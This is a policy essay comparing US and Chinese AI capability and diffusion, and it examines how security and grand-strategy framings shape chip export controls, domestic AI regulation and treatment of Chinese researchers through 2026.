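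Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, applied the idea to China. In a shorter version, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he distinguishes a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to adopt inventions at scale. When the second is much weaker, the country has a diffusion deficit, and people who count its inventions will overrate it. Ding thinks this has happened with China. Its research spending, scientific papers and patents look impressive, but in his book he finds that it trails the United States in software-engineering skills and in companies' use of digital technology. He concluded that the United States was better placed to build the skills that AI requires.

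### Japan and the computer

Ding's chapter on Japan is the clearest test of the two theories because the theories predict opposite results for Japan. By the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, the leading sectors of the day. If the older theory were right, Japan should then have replaced the United States as the leading economy.

Ding argues that the computer was the technology that mattered, and that its effect depended on how many industries learned to use it. American universities set up computer science degrees and trained engineers who could adapt computers to all kinds of businesses. In Japan, computers did not change the service industries deeply enough to raise productivity across the economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity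 boom came only in the 1990s. Ding also tests the link between software-engineering skills and computerisation statistically, across a larger group of countries.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a published discussion of Ding's argument that includes his reply. One contributor, David Kang, thinks Japan failed to match the American economy for simpler reasons. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times America's output per head. Its governments also avoided painful reforms, and the economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding answers that Japan had about half of America's population, that its output per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level, and that its total output reached 71 per cent of America's.

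Ding's figures for Japan are inconsistent. With half as many people, each producing 85 per cent as much, Japan's economy would have been about 43 per cent the size of America's, not 71 per cent. The higher figure probably comes from converting yen into dollars in the mid-1990s, when the yen was strong. Japan was therefore further from overtaking America than Ding suggests, and its failure to do so is weaker evidence for his theory than it first appears. But the narrower finding that Japan led the world in electronics without overtaking America in productivity still holds.

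Kang's calculation is more favorable to China, which has four times America's population and so needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its total output. Ding objects that a large population also uses up resources through welfare and internal security. He measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency, and on that measure China is still further behind the United States than Japan was at its peak.

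Drezner argues that the theory explains the past better than it guides governments today, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which new technologies will prove general-purpose. He also objects that it implies countries settle these contests decades before anyone can see the result, which is further ahead than politicians plan. Two other contributors, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, add that Ding tends to infer good institutions from good outcomes. Ding concedes that he has no fixed formula for the institutions and that their politics needs more study.

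He does make one useful point about the politics. Spreading a technology benefits a great many people, while a policy of dominating one industry benefits a small group. That may help explain why the American debate is about chips and laboratories. Nvidia and Anthropic each have an export policy to lobby for, but it's hard to think of a lobby of that size for teaching accountants to use AI.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

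Estimates differ on how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every leading model on that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Researchers at Stanford University, who publish an annual AI Index, reached a different conclusion. They wrote that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was 2.7 per cent ahead. Epoch and Stanford can't both be right about the same test, so much of the difference must come from their choice of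 tests.

In May 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation that suggested the opposite. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered two possible explanations for the result. One was that DeepSeek may tune its models for public tests, so they do worse on questions its engineers have never seen. The other was that the American government may have found only that American models win on tests that nobody else can run. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while the questions are secret, but publishing them would let developers train on them.

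Converting scores into months of lag adds more uncertainty. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that laboratories release models only every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an American model with the same score to compare. For example, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch's index. OpenAI had released o1-mini, which scored 136.6, four months earlier, and o1, which scored 142.7, one month earlier. R1 was therefore four months or one month behind, depending on the model chosen for comparison. A straight line between the two OpenAI scores puts it about three months behind, and scaling01 prefers smoothed estimates of this sort.

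The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a score of 145.3, with an uncertainty range of about 140 to 153. The best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so that range covers nearly a year of progress.

The lag appears shorter in data from 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This compares types of model, not countries, but it is a reasonable guide to China's lag because the highest-scoring open-weight models on Epoch's list for 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, were Chinese. However, the average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year, so the same index can support either estimate.

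The evidence seems to support a gap of four to eight months. Graylin's estimate of two to three months is shorter than the smallest gap Epoch had found by the end of 2025. Anthropic's "at least several months" is less likely to be wrong, but it is vague.

### Who is ahead on everything else

Chinese laboratories have stayed this close with much less compute. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used about 500 trillion trillion calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 33 times the 15 trillion trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, though it labels both estimates speculative. America also has more money behind its models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of the same Stanford index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. It also counts 50 leading models from the United States and 30 from China,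 a much smaller margin than in the 2024 count that critics of the "AI cold war" narrative cite.

Chinese companies do better at getting their models used. According to The Cipher Brief, developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users. Masoud cites a January 2026 RAND study that found China's share of worldwide chatbot use rose from about 3 per cent to 13 per cent after the release of R1, with the largest gains in developing countries and countries with close ties to China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the spread of Chinese models partly to shortages, which have pushed Chinese developers to compete "along other axes of progress".

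| Measure | Who is ahead | Latest figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | United States | Seven months on average, 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Uncertain by several months; no models from 2026 |
| Best models | United States, narrowly | 2.7 per cent, March 2026 | Stanford, via Business Today | A percentage doesn't convert into time |
| Best models | United States | About eight months, May 2026 | CAISI, via Hacker News | Second-hand; outsiders can't repeat the tests |
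| Compute | United States | Huawei's AI computing output is 4 per cent of Nvidia's, forecast for 2026 | An analysis that Anthropic cites | Counts new chips, not installed ones; leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese firms own or rent |
| Use of open-weight models | Probably China | Over 700 million downloads of Qwen, 2026 | The Cipher Brief | Downloads are not users; no American figure to set beside it |
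| Adoption by firms | United States | Ding's judgement, 2024 | Drezner and colleagues | Older than today's models |
| Public use of chatbots worldwide | Probably the United States | Chinese share about 13 per cent, up from 3 per cent before January 2025 | RAND, via Masoud | Misses AI inside other products |
| Electricity | China | More than twice America's output, 2025 | Buchanan and Collins | Most of it goes to other uses |
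| Industrial robots | China | 54 per cent of the world's new installations, 2024 | International Federation of Robotics, via The Cipher Brief | A robot need not use advanced AI |
| AI researchers | China | About half of the world's, 2026 | The Cipher Brief | Counts where people come from, not where they work |

Adoption by firms is the most important row under Ding's theory, but it has the weakest evidence. Electricity, robots and researchers help a country spread AI, but they don't show that it has. Victor Seow, a historian who took part in the discussion of Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. He warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy up close and prone to overstatement. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff and one that has rebuilt its billing department around AI may both say in a survey that they use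 it.

Because of this gap in the evidence, people who agree that diffusion matters most can still disagree about who is winning. The Cipher Brief's contributors think China is probably ahead, citing its power stations, robots and cheap open models. Ding thought in 2024 that America was better placed, based on skills and companies' use of software. The answer may differ by industry. Robots and electricity matter a great deal in a car factory, but an insurance office needs people who can fit software to its work. China's AI Plus programme, which aims to put AI into industry, services and government, is in effect trying to remove the deficit Ding described.

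Ding's theory concerns economic power over decades. It gives no reason to doubt that a few months' lead in hacking tools could matter during a blockade of Taiwan, so it is not much of an objection to the weaker form of the security case.

### If AI supplies its own skilled workers

A believer in the strong form can accept all of Ding's history and still deny that AI will repeat it. Earlier technologies such as the dynamo took decades to spread because engineers had to train, managers had to redesign factories, and workers had to learn new jobs, all without the technology itself being able to teach them.

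An AI system that could do most office and research work would bring with it the skills needed to use it. A firm wouldn't have to train its accountants to use a system that could do the accounts, learn the firm's old software from the manuals and rewrite the firm's procedures to work with AI. Its developer could also run as many copies as the available chips allowed. Wei and Solingen ask Ding whether AI is a special case "insofar as it replaces workers at an accelerated rate", so that its ability to copy itself drives its spread.

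If AI can do the work of human engineers, the country with the best model could gain the equivalent of millions of engineers within months. It might set them to work on weapons, cyber operations and AI research itself, which is how supporters of the security framing expect a lead to compound. A broad base of human engineers, which Ding thinks decides these contests, would lose much of its value.

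This is a serious argument, but it requires both fast progress and rivals who are slow to copy it. Masoud writes that if progress is fast and copying is easy, extra compute gives a temporary advantage at best, and the countries that fit AI into their institutions quickest do well. If progress is slower and chips and data centres stay scarce, he writes, whoever controls them has lasting power over everyone else. He does not discuss fast progress that is hard to copy, which the strong security case requires. Chinese models are four to eight months behind and were apparently trained on a fraction of the compute, so copying does not look hard at present.

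Each copy of an AI worker would need chips for as long as it ran, so a country with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies of the same model. America's advantage in chips would then matter more than its lead of a few months in model quality. If the reply to Ding is correct, it is a better argument for export controls than for a sprint to the next model.

### The evidence from 2026

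Some of the 2026 evidence favours the view that AI will break the pattern. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index reports that the best models now do better than people on some tests of science and coding, along with productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent and a 20 per cent fall in entry-level jobs. ChatGPT had been available for little more than three years, whereas the gains in Ding's cases took decades. The fall in jobs is harder to interpret, since companies also hire fewer beginners when business is slow.

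But AI's gains on particular tasks produce smaller gains in national output. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and AI makes that part 50 per cent faster, the programmer saves about a ninth of the week. The company gains less than that if the finished code waits for a security review, and the country gains less again if few other companies use AI this way. In October 2025 Drezner wrote that the benefit of spreading AI "remains unclear". The American armed forces also adopt AI more slowly than it advances, because approving new models takes them a long time.

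AI is further behind in physical work. In the Stanford figures, robots succeed at 12 per cent of real-world tasks. A country that automated its offices would still need people to build its power lines and ships, so China's strength in manufacturing would keep much of its value.

The best evidence for the other side comes from AI companies, which say that their own models do a growing share of the work in their laboratories. A laboratory is about the easiest place for AI to take over skilled work, because the staff understand the technology, do nearly everything on computers, and don't need an outside customer to approve the change. The laboratories may therefore be an early sign of what will happen in other offices, or they may be a special case.

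Epoch's index is an outside check on whether this help has sped up progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If AI's growing part in research were already making a large difference, the line should have started to curve upwards. Points may become harder to earn as scores rise, so a straight line could hide some acceleration, and AISI's results on cyber tasks do show progress speeding up. But the index so far shows no sign of the runaway improvement that would turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

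Over the next few years, the most informative cases may be ordinary firms with hardly any technical staff, such as a regional insurer or a small manufacturer. Ding's theory implies that these firms will be among the last to gain from AI. If they begin handing whole departments over to AI without years of retraining, the history behind the theory will be a much poorer guide to how AI spreads.

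## How does each framing change the choices open to governments?

The choice of framing matters in practice only if it leads officials to different decisions. Three American decisions provide a test: which AI chips companies may sell to China, how strictly to regulate AI at home, and how far to welcome Chinese scientists. An official's framing affects the question she asks, the evidence she looks for, which department takes charge and which options get discussed, but it doesn't always change the decision.

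### Chip controls from 2022 to the H200

The export controls that the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, equipment for making them and computers that contain them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* calls them the biggest change in American policy on technology exports to China in decades. Their stated aim was mainly military. In a 2024 press release, the Bureau said that advanced AI could make military planning faster and more accurate, help with radar, jamming and electronic warfare, and help governments track their citizens.

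The controls applied to chips above certain levels of performance, so Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below them. In October 2023 the administration widened the rules to cover those chips and restricted sales to some Middle Eastern countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed within the new limits. It was weaker than the best American chips but good at inference, which means running a trained model. Manufacturers objected to the whole approach in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), arguing that sales abroad pay for the research that keeps American firms ahead.

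In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). "Diffusion" here means the spread of chips and models between countries, not through an economy. Close allies could buy almost freely, while most other countries faced limits. A new control covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Washington was now trying to influence where companies built large data centres, a much wider aim than keeping chips from the Chinese army.

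Chip companies and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally replace it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that in the meantime nobody was sure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

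The administration also blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed to allow them again in July after Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, lobbied Trump in person. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had no American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials took offence and told developers not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned all purchases of Nvidia chips.

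The more powerful H200 followed a similar sequence. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell it to China under a "presumption of denial", so exporters could expect a refusal. It then moved to case-by-case review, but kept the presumption for Chinese companies' branches outside China. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Washington was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue. It also describes licensing records, released by a House committee in November 2026, that show officials approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips, more than 30 per cent of them for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Tencent was already on that list when it received permission to buy 150,000. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three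 unnamed people, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then Beijing was limiting the trade too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was issuing import licences case by case and making companies keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It then stopped shipping, even where Washington had already approved the sale. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)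 quotes Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, describing a world in which "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

### The rule before the Shenzhen summit

In mid-November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls again, this time to address rented chips. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences to buy chips, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but that did not settle whether they could rent them.

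Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. The fastest chips eligible for China under the January rule score just under 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the limit. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those five countries.

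The aim had changed since 2022. The text Johnson quotes is about denying companies from countries of concern the use of American chips to train advanced models. That wording applies equally to Chinese companies that supply the army and those with no military customers.

The bureau also claims that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which mocks the idea. Another law firm's briefing, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to restrict it.

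The security and economic agencies did not take the positions their names suggest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ANI's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*, citing CNN, reports that the Commerce Department, which holds the export-control powers, had resisted the rule for some time, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, pushed for it. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Trump said that one of his two secretaries wanted "to be friendly with China" and the other wanted a blow-up, and that both views were acceptable.

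A scandal probably explains the timing better than any change of doctrine. Stan (2026) writes in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Huang resigned on 12 November, following reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities were investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules, and Beijing denies that the former executive was a spy. Members of Congress were asking why the Commerce Department had not acted against the company, and both they and the White House had an interest in being seen to close loopholes.

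### Denial and dependence

Both sides in the dispute over H20 and H200 sales agreed that the aim was national strength. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep that endangers the United States' economic and military edge". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, likewise said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best chips were "simply not for sale" to America's foremost enemy and that the November rule would protect America's lead in the AI race. On the other side, Huang and Lutnick defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology, and the bureau called the H200 rule a national-security measure.

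Denial and dependence are two theories of how to reach the same goal, and each relies on checkable facts. Denial works if chips are what holds Chinese developers back, if officials can enforce the ban, and if the years gained are worth more than the boost the ban gives Huawei. Dependence works if Chinese companies build their products around Nvidia's chips and software, if that takes customers from Huawei, and if Washington can later use the dependence as leverage. The last condition is hard to meet because leverage requires America to be prepared to cut off supply. It had already done so with the H20, which gave Chinese buyers every reason to keep a domestic supplier. Lutnick strengthened that reason by announcing the plan on television.

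An official who holds the security framing would give most weight to the first theory. She would consider a ban, a licence or a lower performance limit, but would hardly consider selling chips as part of a trade deal. When the administration asked for comments on its AI plan in March 2025, the consensus was so strong that no major technology company suggested China should get leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World, even though some had billions of dollars to gain. By July the H20 sales were back, which shows how quickly an option can return once a company gets the attention of someone powerful.

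An official who holds the grand-strategy framing also cares about Huawei's growth, American buyers and third countries, so she could consider worldwide quotas agreed with allies, conditional sales of older chips, or trading chip access for something Beijing controls. She would find it hard to defend a strict American ban that left allies free to sell substitutes. Within this framing, she could still decide for or against selling. The Biden rule of January 2025 and Trump's H200 rule were both wide in scope, but the first tightened export controls and the second loosened them.

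### Whether the controls worked

Whether the export controls have worked depends on their aim. If the aim was to reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies, they have had a real effect. Huawei can't yet fill the gap, and Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage. Those complaints seem credible, because the laboratories have investors to reassure and therefore an interest in denying a shortage.

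But China has still obtained a good deal of computing power despite the controls. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computers could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. This is a projection, and the institute favours tight controls, but trade figures are consistent with it. According to the National Law Review, as the bureau tightened the rules on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies.

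Singh also reports an unconfirmed claim, posted on X by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. Even if he is right, that would not prove smuggling, because the companies may have rented the chips abroad while the rules were unclear. Much of the leak came from that gap in the rules, which the administration could have closed in May 2025.

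The evidence is weaker if the aim was to hold back Chinese AI models. Phenomenal World describes a catch-22: either the ban kept American chips from DeepSeek, and its R1 model proved that Chinese firms could manage without them, or the ban failed and DeepSeek got the chips anyway. Neither conclusion clearly follows, because DeepSeek said it trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China under the 2022 rule and could sell there legally until the 2023 rule. R1 is therefore little evidence of what a company could do under the stricter controls, which take a year or two to have an effect. Controls can also slow a rival without stopping it.

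The best Chinese models have not fallen further behind as the controls tightened, contrary to the expectation that the controls would produce a growing lead. The controls may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how large the lag would have been without them. With more chips, Chinese laboratories might have drawn level.

There is almost no public evidence on whether the chip export controls are achieving their stated military aim. The Chinese army doesn't disclose which chips it uses, and a targeting system needs far less computing power than training a large model, so a few thousand smuggled chips might be enough. The administration's licensing record also makes that aim hard to take at face value in 2026.

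Export controls plausibly helped Huawei, but their effect is hard to separate from that of Beijing's own choices. James reports that domestic chips have taken over much of the Chinese market. By then, though, Chinese officials were turning away American chips that Washington had agreed to sell. They did so to protect a domestic industry, even though buying the chips would have been a quicker route to better AI. Free sales would probably have met some of the same resistance, so the theory that sales would keep China dependent on American chips has done no better in practice than denial. That theory was never fully tested, largely because China refused the chips.

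Any verdict on the controls must also account for how often they have changed. In four years, Washington imposed them, tightened them, extended them to the world, dropped the extension, banned a chip, lifted the ban, licensed a better chip and then closed the rental market. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports strict controls, called the November rule the "first good-faith effort" to close loopholes in a year and a half, according to ANI. Supporters can fairly say that nobody has tested consistent denial. Opponents can reply that a policy that depends on several years of steady enforcement doesn't suit a government that changes course every few months.

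### AI regulation at home

Fear of China has led the US government to restrict what American companies may sell, through export controls, but it has more often helped those companies resist restrictions on what they may build. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. People who accept it believe that every month gained by developing AI faster adds more to national security than any oversight could.

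Abiri argues that race language turns ordinary policy choices into questions of survival. Suppose a state is considering a law that would require employers to check their hiring software for bias. Legislators would normally ask whether the checks reduce discrimination and what they would cost a small firm. If they accept the Regulation Sacrifice, they must first ask whether the law would help China. An AI company's lobbyist has much more to say about that than an employment lawyer does. Abiri's example is the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it.

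Companies made the same connection in March 2025 in their comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that in the global competition over AI, "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Both asked Washington to override state AI laws. Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris a month earlier, had said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Such statements may be true, but they are of little help to a legislator, who needs to know how many months a particular rule would delay American AI development and how much that delay would matter.

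Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules cause serious delay, and racing without safeguards leaves the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This is a good argument against giving up permanent safeguards for lasting dominance. It is less effective against the weaker form of the security case, because a small delay could close a small gap.

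Abiri's argument about delay relies a good deal on research into environmental rules, including a review that found their effects on competitiveness were generally small. He adds that emission standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. The comparison is imperfect because those standards gave carmakers a market for electric cars, whereas three months of required testing only delays the sale of the same AI model.

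Some rules do slow developers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the European Union's privacy law took effect. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive, but a loss that large must have included useful ones. The law also hurt small developers more than large companies that can afford lawyers, so a badly written AI law could protect OpenAI and Google from competitors while doing nothing to slow China.

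How much regulation slows AI development depends heavily on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan takes a few employees a few weeks. A licence that a company must obtain before it trains a model could hold up the whole project, and sometimes it is meant to. A slow connection to the electricity grid may well delay frontier companies more than either rule. A legislator who worries about speed would do better to estimate the delay from each rule than to oppose or support regulation in general.

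Abiri's last argument is that deregulation damages security itself. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, wider access to biological weapons in the medium term and uncontrollable AI in the long term. This argument is convincing for rules on the most capable models, such as tests for whether they can help with weapons, but it has little to do with the hiring law, which needs a separate justification. He risks making the same mistake as his opponents by defending regulation as a whole on national security grounds.

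The security framing sometimes favours more rules. An official who holds it considers how dangerous a model is and who could steal it, and might want the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies to run compulsory testing and strict security at the laboratories. The November chip rule, probably the most demanding federal rule on AI companies and their suppliers in this period, takes up 132 pages and requires data centres abroad to investigate their customers. The security framing leaves out rules that don't concern an adversary, such as those on privacy or bias.

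Under the grand-strategy framing, governments regulate AI partly to get people to use it. They would look at whether patients, workers and small businesses trust the technology, and Congress, the states and the ordinary regulators would take the lead. Their options would include privacy law, liability for harm and rules for particular industries. A ten-year ban on state laws looks reckless under this framing because it would remove protections before anything replaced them. But the framing doesn't always lead to more regulation, since Lonergan and Jensen adopt it and want lighter rules.

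### Scientists from China

The framing most clearly affects how governments treat foreign researchers. Officials who worry about research security want to stop rival governments from taking the results of American research through theft, hidden contracts or pressure on scientists with family abroad. Officials who worry about talent want the best scientists, who are often the same people the first group worries about, to come to America and stay.

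In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. The threat was real, and in 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology from American companies. But of the 77 initiative cases that *MIT Technology Review* identified in December 2021, only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. A growing share concerned "research integrity", usually a professor's failure to tell a university or a funding agency about ties to China. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of all defendants, though some cases were still open.

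Several of the academic cases failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not reach a verdict. The best-known person convicted was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist not of Chinese descent, who had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment scheme. He later took a post in Shenzhen. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in its cases, but that the programme had fed a "harmful perception" that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

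The China Initiative's wider effect on science is harder to measure. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, and many who considered leaving may stay. Behaviour gives firmer evidence. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who came became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The initiative began only towards the end of that period, so it can't be the main cause. Tariffs,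 visa delays and general hostility must have contributed.

These losses matter more in AI than in most fields. MacroPolo, a research group that followed Chinese policy, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. If a policy frightened off even a tenth of those with Chinese degrees, American laboratories would lose many skilled people, some of whom would go to work for China.

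Officials who hold the security framing ask who might carry knowledge to China. They look at espionage cases and military links, rely on the Federal Bureau of Investigation and visa officers, and consider prosecutions, visa bans and disclosure rules. They tend not to count scientists who never applied, because there is no record of them. Officials who hold the grand-strategy framing ask where the best people will be working in ten years. They look at how many students stay, and would turn to universities and to Congress, which sets the limits on permanent residence. They could propose automatic residence for people who finish doctorates in AI, but they might overlook the few students whom Chinese agencies do direct.

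The two approaches conflict less than their supporters suggest. The government can prosecute theft without a programme like the China Initiative. In 2024, two years after that programme ended, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. The programme mostly added disclosure cases against scientists. A clear reporting rule, with a chance to correct mistakes, could have resolved many of these with less harm. Here the security framing led officials to a worse policy even by its own standard, because driving able researchers towards China also harms security.

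### Where interests and bargaining decided

The table shows what each framing highlights and what it tends to hide. These are tendencies, and officials often mix the two framings.

| Decision and framing | Question | Evidence that counts | Who leads | Options that appear | Options that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports, security | Would the sale strengthen Chinese AI or the army? | Chip speed, military ties, smuggling | Export-control and defence officials | Bans, licences, limits on renting | Sales as part of a trade deal |
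| Chip exports, grand strategy | What should the chip trade achieve over decades? | Research budgets, Huawei's growth, allies' reactions | White House with trade and foreign-policy officials | Allied quotas, conditional sales, swaps | A strict ban that allies don't share |
| AI rules at home, security | Would the rule slow America or stop a dangerous model? | Months of delay, weapons tests, theft | White House, Commerce, intelligence agencies | Ban on state laws; or compulsory testing | Rules on privacy and bias |
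| AI rules at home, grand strategy | Would the rule help people to use AI well? | Trust, harm, effects on small firms | Congress, states, regulators | Privacy law, liability, industry rules | A long ban with no replacement |
| Chinese researchers, security | Who might take knowledge to China? | Espionage cases, undisclosed ties | Justice Department, visa officers | Prosecutions, visa bans, disclosure | Easier permanent residence |
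| Chinese researchers, grand strategy | Where will the best people work? | Arrivals, departures, stay rates | Congress, universities | Residence for graduates, clear reporting rules | Broad suspicion by nationality |

Several outcomes had little to do with how the competition was framed. The House passed the ban on state AI laws with the strongest race language available, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. The opposition came from domestic interests rather than a wider strategy. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, parents' groups wanted states to protect children online, and Tennessee's musicians wanted to keep a law against AI copies of their voices. In December, Trump revived the idea with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

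In 2025 the State Department announced plans to cancel the visas of Chinese students. Phenomenal World reports that officials soon dropped the idea when they saw that it would not influence the trade talks. If the students had been a grave security risk, or if America had badly needed their talent, the government would not have used their visas as a bargaining chip.

Export controls also became part of the bargaining. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, as part of a truce in which China put off new limits on rare-earth exports. The case for treating subsidiaries as a risk had not weakened in that time, but China could restrict rare earths, which America needed more than the new rule. The H20 and H200 decisions fit this pattern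 too, since they depended on Huang's access to the president, the state of the trade talks and, in the end, Beijing's import licences.

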